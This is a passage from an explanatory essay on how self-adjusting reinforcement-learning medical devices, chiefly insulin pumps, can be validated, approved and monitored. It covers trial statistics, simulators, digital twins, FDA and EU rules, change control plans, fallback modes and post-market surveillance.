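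For comparison, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years with older automated pumps. The trial assigned 129 people to those pumps for six months, or about 65 patient-years, so this rate probably reflects only one event and is very uncertain. If the rate is roughly right, the chance of seeing even one severe low in the BPS_RL home week is about 0.6%. If the RL module made severe lows ten times as common, that chance would rise to only 5%, and 19 out of 20 such trials would still record none.

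Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per patient-year takes 30 patient-years without an event, for example 120 people for three months. That limit is still more than five times the rate with the older pumps. Lowering it to the older pumps' rate would take 165 event-free patient-years, and a pump exactly as safe as the older ones would have only a 5% chance of achieving that. To show that an RL pump is no worse than existing ones, developers therefore need a much larger trial that counts events in people using each type of pump.

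The formula can also understate the danger when risk is concentrated in a few patients. In the earlier example of 100 patients, five were in grave danger and the rest were fine. A random sample of 16 has a 41% chance of including none of the five, and the chance is higher if the trial excludes people with recent severe lows. Following the same 16 people for longer wouldn't solve this.

Researchers who run early trials can fairly reply that these trials test feasibility and aren't meant to measure rare harm. Exposing thousands of people to an untested policy to measure that harm precisely would be unethical. A small trial can show whether the sensor, phone and pump work together and whether the policy does something obviously wrong. If a fault affects one user in five, a trial of 16 people has a 97% chance of revealing it. The trial can also measure how long each participant's glucose stays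 below 70 mg/dL, even if nobody has a severe low. The UVA design suits this purpose well because participants use the module with staff nearby before taking it home.

The reply justifies running the trial, but it doesn't make "no severe events" proof of safety, even though the phrase "safety and feasibility" in so many titles encourages that reading. A better report would give the total exposure and the upper limit on the event rate alongside the count of zero. The same applies outside diabetes. Gao and colleagues tested RL brain stimulation for about 15 hours in total, so even a record with no events would be compatible with a rate as high as one serious event every five hours. In ADAPT-PD, by contrast, patients could continue on Medtronic's threshold rules for ten months.

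Patient exposure can accumulate across trials as long as they test the same policy. The hotel stay, the week at home and a four-week follow-up would total about 4.2 patient-years if BPS_RL did not change. If the developers retrain it between trials, the data from earlier trials are evidence about a different policy.

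## How can a controller that differs in every patient be validated and approved?

Regulators normally approve a product that stays the same. The manufacturer tests one design and sells copies of it, so a trial of the design is evidence about every copy. If a device tunes itself to its wearer, 10,000 patients can end up with 10,000 different controllers, and no trial will have covered most of them. One patient's controller may also change over a few months.

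Some medical devices already routinely differ between patients. Clinicians program each pacemaker and brain stimulator for its user, and CamAPS FX revises its estimates of the user's insulin sensitivity. But these adjustments change a few named settings inside a fixed program, whereas RL can change thousands of network weights, none of which has a clinical meaning that a reviewer could check.

### Four things a regulator could approve

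| Object of approval | What the manufacturer has to test | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen policy | The exact software, in patients who represent the intended users | Patients unlike those in the tests, and changes in the body over the years |
| The range of permitted settings | Every combination that a patient's device could reach | Combinations that are safe for most people but not for this one |
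| The updating procedure | Many complete runs, including runs on bad data and on patients who change | Harmful updates that are rare |
| An independent safety layer | The layer together with the worst policy it might have to restrain | Any harm the layer doesn't measure |

A frozen policy is closest to an ordinary product because every patient has the same software, so trial results can be pooled. It can still treat patients differently because its inputs include each patient's history.

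The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests an analysis showing that the device meets its specification across all combinations of its adjustable settings. This is feasible for a few settings, but not for a neural network's weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. With six settings of ten levels each, testing every combination for a day on 300 virtual patients takes 300 million simulated days. If a processor simulates a day in a tenth of a second, 1,000 processors need just over eight hours.

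However, no single range of settings suits everyone. One unit of insulin per 5 g of carbohydrate may be right for an insulin-resistant adult, but at that setting a small child who needs one unit per 25 g would get 10 units for a 50 g meal instead of two. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the rule that adjusts the settings can't move any patient's device to settings that are dangerous for that patient.

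Approving the updating procedure means testing the procedure itself. Testers would run it on many virtual patients, simulate missed meals and sensor drift, change some of the patients partway through, and check every intermediate policy as well as the last one. A low risk per update may still add up to a high risk over many updates. The method of Thomas and colleagues can limit the chance of a harmful change to 5% per update. With an update every three months for ten years, the chance of at least one harmful change could be as high as 87%, if the errors are independent. Keeping the ten-year risk to 5% requires a limit of about 0.13% per update.

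If the regulator approves an independent safety layer, the manufacturer could replace the policy behind it without repeating every safety test. But the layer must then keep the patient safe with any policy, including one that always requests the maximum dose and one that never gives insulin. A layer that guards only against low glucose would never override the policy that withholds insulin, even as the patient developed ketoacidosis.

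### The simulator that replaced animal trials

All four options rely on simulation, which for insulin usually means the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator. Its makers, at the universities of Virginia and Padova, started with 204 people without diabetes. Each ate a meal, and chemical tracers let the researchers measure glucose from the gut and glucose from the liver separately. The researchers used these measurements to estimate more than two dozen parameters for each person and how the parameters varied together. To represent type 1 diabetes, they then removed insulin secretion from the model and adjusted some of the parameter averages. Each virtual patient is drawn at random from the resulting distribution, so traits that tend to occur together in people also tend to occur together in the simulator.

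The 2008 version of the simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. That January, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Developers can use simulator results to support a request to start human trials, but not to replace them. The decision was reasonable, since animals are a poor guide to human glucose responses and no animal study could include 300 such different individuals. Many RL studies use an open-source copy with only 30 virtual patients, but the FDA's decision applied to the original.

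In the 2008 version, a patient's insulin sensitivity did not vary during the day, and the body did not release glucagon when glucose fell. Revisions in 2013 and 2018 added glucagon and variation in sensitivity during the day. The standard versions still leave out exercise, illness, stress, alcohol, pregnancy and the fat and protein in a meal.

One published study compared the 2013 version of the simulator with 96 after-meal glucose curves from 24 people with type 1 diabetes. This is useful evidence about ordinary meals and doses, but a learned policy may choose doses that no earlier controller would have given, and nobody has checked the simulator's predictions for those.

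### Training and testing on the same simulator

RL finds whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose simulated glucose never falls by more than 10 mg/dL overnight once dinner is absorbed. A policy can learn to give large dinner doses that prevent high readings and leave glucose at 82 by midnight, because in the simulator it will not then drop below 72. The glucose of a real patient who played football that afternoon might fall by 30, to 52. Testing on new virtual patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because the simulator doesn't include exercise.

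The FDA states that the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and may include more of the body's responses. An insulin developer could train on UVA/Padova and test on the separately built Cambridge simulator. This helps only where the two models have different errors, and both could still fail to account for the football match.

The FDA also points manufacturers to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging whether a model is credible. The manufacturer first defines the context of use, the question the model will help answer. The evidence required depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulator that only helps choose between two designs needs less evidence than one that replaces a human trial.

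In V&V 40, verification means checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, and validation means comparing the model's predictions with real measurements. The FDA wants those measurements to be independent of the data used to build the model. It also asks manufacturers to assess whether the comparison is relevant to the intended use. For instance, accurate predictions of average glucose after breakfast wouldn't establish that a simulator can predict how many severe lows occur at night.

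A software-only simulation can also miss hardware faults. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device exchanges signals with a virtual patient in real time, so testers can see whether a slow chip delays a dose or a pump delivers less than the software specified.

### Digital twins of one patient

A digital twin is a model that engineers fit to one patient's data. It could let a device try out a new setting without risk to the patient, provided that the data identify the right model. Often they don't, because several sets of parameters fit equally well. For example, if someone always takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, it can be hard to separate the insulin's effect on their blood glucose from the carbohydrate's.

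| | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in glucose per gram of carbohydrate | 4 mg/dL | 3 mg/dL |
| Fall in glucose per unit of insulin | 40 mg/dL | 30 mg/dL |
| Net change after 60 g and 6 units | 240 − 240 = 0 | 180 − 180 = 0 |
| Glucose after 3 units without food, starting at 180 | 60 mg/dL | 90 mg/dL |

Both twins predict the same net change after every meal in the record, however many months it covers. A policy trained on Twin B could give 3 units to correct a reading of 180, and if the patient is like Twin A, glucose would fall to 60. Actual readings also show timing, which narrows the choice because food and insulin act at different speeds. But with sensor error and unrecorded snacks, many combinations of food and insulin effects still fit the readings. A test dose of half a unit would lower glucose by 20 in one twin and 15 in the other, a difference too small to detect with a sensor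 that can be wrong by 10.

As with an uncertain insulin sensitivity, it is safer to give only doses that are acceptable in every twin that fits the data. For these two twins, the largest correction dose that keeps glucose at 70 or above, starting from 180, is 2.75 units.

Some methods add an extra signal to a twin to account for everything its equations can't explain, so that it reproduces the record exactly. Developers then replay the same days with different insulin doses. The results are misleading when a different dose would have changed the patient's behaviour. If she ate a biscuit because her glucose was falling, the replay still includes the biscuit even when a smaller dose would have prevented the fall, so the smaller dose looks worse than it is.

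A regulator can't inspect every patient's twin, so it would have to approve the fitting procedure, including a rule for rejecting bad fits. For example, the software could fit a twin to three weeks of data and forecast the fourth. If the forecasts missed by more than a preset amount, the patient would stay on the standard settings. Ideally the dosing would change a little in the fourth week, because a twin can forecast an unchanged routine well without correctly modelling how the patient responds to dosing.

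### What US rules require

Pacemakers, defibrillators and deep brain stimulators generally need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Insulin-dosing software has had an easier route since 2019, when the FDA authorised Control-IQ and created a device class called interoperable automated glycaemic controllers. These can work with any sensor and pump that meet stated specifications.

In exchange, manufacturers must meet special controls in the federal regulation 21 CFR 862.1356. They need clinical data that represent the intended users and a study showing that people can operate the software safely. Therapy must stay safe when the link to the sensor or pump drops out and returns. The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after release to look for rare harm. A learned policy makes interoperability harder, because a sensor with a different lag would cause a distribution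 shift even if it met the accuracy specification.

The closed-loop guidance covers more devices, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how patients differ from each other, how one patient changes over time, and how the device performs in the worst foreseeable cases. It recommends considering limits on the dose, how fast it changes and the total delivered, including any dose the body has not yet responded to.

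For machine learning, the FDA asks developers to describe the model, the training and how the patients in the data represent the intended users. A developer who trained on virtual patients would presumably have to justify how those patients represent the intended users. The FDA's guidance contains no specific tests for learned controllers and refers developers to the agency for advice. The guidance covers implants only in part, because long-term use raises further questions.

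The FDA refers to the 2020 edition of IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers, for most of the engineering detail. Manufacturers following it specify how quickly the device responds, how far it overshoots its target and how it copes with disturbances. If the target is 110 mg/dL, overshooting by 45 as glucose falls takes the patient to 65, which is hypoglycaemia. Testers can measure these responses without understanding how the policy works. But a neural network that behaves well when glucose starts at 180 may overshoot badly from 250, so testers need to try many starting points.

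The most important rule for online adaptation covers predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety, but a December 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of each change, a protocol for testing and installing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

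A predetermined change control plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and "local" changes that differ between clinics or individual patients. The manufacturer has to explain which conditions trigger local changes. The FDA suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates and recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), still allows automatic and patient-specific changes within the device's intended use, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

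A workable plan for a pump might let the software change the background insulin rate by up to 5% a week, between 80% and 120% of the clinician's setting. That is specific enough to test, whereas "The network will continue to improve through RL" is not. But if the wearer gives birth and her insulin needs halve, the lowest permitted rate is 60% more than she needs. The limits that make routine updates safe also stop the device from adapting to a large, real change, so the plan needs a rule for leaving automatic control.

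The FDA's examples are more cautious than its rules. In the example closest to a closed-loop device, software recommends ventilator settings and a healthcare provider programs them. The manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and installs it only at the relevant sites. If the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan, it needs a new submission. None of the six examples involves software that retrains itself or treats a patient unaided. The FDA also encourages early discussion of plans for life-sustaining and implantable devices.

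The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) sets out five principles for such plans that US, Canadian and British regulators agreed on. Broader FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

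### What changed in Europe in July 2026

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest-risk class, along with pacemakers and other active implants. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess devices, reviews the design and the clinical evidence. It must also approve later changes that could affect safety or performance.

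The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties on matters such as training data, human oversight and risk management. Lawmakers argued over whether medical devices should be exempt. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) describes a European Parliament proposal to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where AI requirements apply to products mainly through their own sector's laws.

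That proposal failed. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and leaves medical devices in Section A. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the full high-risk rules apply directly to products in that section. Machinery did get an exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026).

Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for the AI Act's rules on AI in devices that need a notified body, a year later than before. Some of the Act's requirements will not apply where the MDR already protects patients at least as well, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

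The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or optimises performance, provided that its failure creates no health risk. The maker of a brain stimulator would have a weak case for using this exclusion to keep a battery-saving module outside the high-risk rules, because a failure could leave the patient with too little stimulation, which can cause a fall. The case would be even weaker for a policy that sets insulin doses.

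For devices that learn, Article 43(4) of the Act is the closest European equivalent to the American plan. Changes that the provider defined in advance and the original assessment covered don't count as a substantial modification. Devices already in use before August 2028 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, and a recital to the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An older pump's planned self-adjustments therefore probably wouldn't bring it under those rules, but a redesigned learning algorithm probably would.

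### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault. The FDA gives the example of a drug pump that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. With insulin, the right rate depends on what the policy did beforehand. If it has just given 4 units for a meal, continuing the background rate adds insulin to a dose whose effect the pump can no longer monitor. Testers therefore need to trigger the fallback at the riskiest moments, such as just after a meal dose, as well as in steady conditions.

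A learned policy can also fail when the hardware and code work correctly, for example when the patient has a fever and the policy was never trained on one. The device needs a measurable sign that conditions differ from those in training, such as forecasts that have missed in the same direction for several hours. It also needs a rule for returning to automatic control, or it may repeatedly switch in and out of it.

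The available fallback differs by device. A pacemaker can pace at a fixed rate. A defibrillator has no equally safe default, because both shocking and not shocking can kill. A learned rule for detecting lethal rhythms would therefore need a conventional detector running alongside it.

Fallback often relies on a person, but the FDA warns that users can forget how to make decisions that the machine normally makes for them. For example, someone may have to calculate a mealtime dose after five years without doing so. If the safety argument depends on the user stepping in, the FDA expects tests with users to show that this protection is adequate.

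### Putting the evidence into one argument

An assurance case sets out a claim about safety, the reasoning behind it and the evidence for each step. The FDA has recommended one for infusion pumps since at least 2014. For a self-adjusting insulin pump, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No update changes the background rate by more than 5% | A proof about the code | Whether 5% is safe for every patient |
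| Permitted settings rarely cause severe lows | Two simulators and a trial | Exercise, illness and events too rare for the trial |
| The pump recognises patients unlike those in the tests | Simulated illness, pregnancy and sensor drift | Changes too gradual to trigger the monitor |
| The user can take over | A study with trained users | Sleep, confusion and lost skills |

Malhotra and colleagues propose listing every unproven property and unmet assumption in the manufacturer's risk file when the device goes on sale. Manufacturers already record known software defects and justify leaving them unfixed. For an RL device, the unproven properties and unmet assumptions may outnumber the known defects. After a change, the team would repeat only the proofs that the change invalidates. A weekly adjustment within approved limits might invalidate none, while retraining the network would invalidate every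 proof about its outputs.

An assurance case can also be written to justify a decision already made. A British Nimrod aircraft had an assurance case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers of a medical device should therefore look for evidence against each claim, such as results from the virtual patients who did worst.

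### Monitoring after release

Trials before release are too small to measure rare harm, so detecting it depends on monitoring after release. The record of AI devices in general is not reassuring. Reuters describes a study that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

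Most of these devices analyse images or signals, and few deliver treatment. A recall can also involve a minor fault that harmed nobody. The recall figures are therefore better evidence that premarket review misses faults than that AI dosing is dangerous.

Reports of individual injuries are hard to interpret too. Reuters found that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving a surgical navigation system since its maker added AI, compared with eight before. The system's current owner denies any causal link, and the FDA's reports aren't designed to establish one. A rise in reports can also reflect wider use or more publicity.

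Harm in a small subgroup can go unnoticed in the total count. Suppose that 10,000 people use an insulin pump with a learned control policy, and that episodes of severe hypoglycaemia occur at 1.82 per 100 patient-years, the rate with older automated pumps. The manufacturer expects 182 episodes a year. If the policy increases the rate fivefold in 200 users with kidney disease, their count rises from about 3.6 to about 18, but the total rises only to about 197, which is within normal variation.

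The manufacturer can detect this if it counts the subgroup separately, but checking many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. With 100 groups of this size, setting the alarm at 12 events in a year keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 4%. This threshold would catch the fivefold increase about 95% of the time, after roughly 15 extra severe lows. If users report only half of all events, the manufacturer has to lower the threshold to 9, and the chance of detection drops to about 56%.

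Pumps can improve on this because they log glucose automatically. Hours spent at very low glucose are far more common than severe lows, so an increase in those hours shows up sooner and doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. The manufacturer may not know which users have kidney disease, but it can look for what the worst-off 1% have in common. It can also compare each user with their own earlier record, though illness or a new drug may explain a change.

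When a controller adapts online, the log must record which settings were active at each moment so that investigators can tell whether a bad night came from the approved starting policy or from last week's update. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how they will detect worse performance in subgroups, respond to patients they hadn't recognised as high-risk and, where applicable, return a device to an earlier version. The MDR requires manufacturers of class III devices to update a safety report at least once a year, which is far too infrequent to be the main safeguard for a pump that changes every week.

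### Can present law handle devices that change?

Supporters of the present framework can point out that regulators already have most of the necessary powers. The FDA can approve planned changes, including automatic and patient-specific ones, and require data after release. The AI Act also provides for systems that continue to learn. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026), written before the amendment passed, argues that the MDR's broad framework can address many AI concerns through targeted guidance, but acknowledges that the AI Act deals more explicitly with bias and training data quality. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026), from the industry's trade association, regards the lack of a separate approach for medical technology as a main feature of the deal, because manufacturers still face parallel requirements.

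The first objection is that the US system is old. In KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), a former FDA official discusses how the agency applies a framework from 1976 to technology that learns and changes. Many devices reach the US market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the law requires comparing the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. That gives reviewers a fixed reference, but after several years it may not resemble any device still in use.

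Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key employees. A spokesperson for its parent department said it was looking to increase capacity. Reviewing a procedure for updating a controller takes more work than reviewing a finished controller, because the reviewer has to consider policies that don't exist yet.

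The law seems adequate for a device that adjusts a few settings within tested limits, even if the guidance is incomplete. It provides no good way to approve a network that can rewrite itself without limits inside a patient. New legislation wouldn't solve that problem, because even if it permitted such a device, the manufacturer would still have no test showing that the policies the network learns later will be safe.
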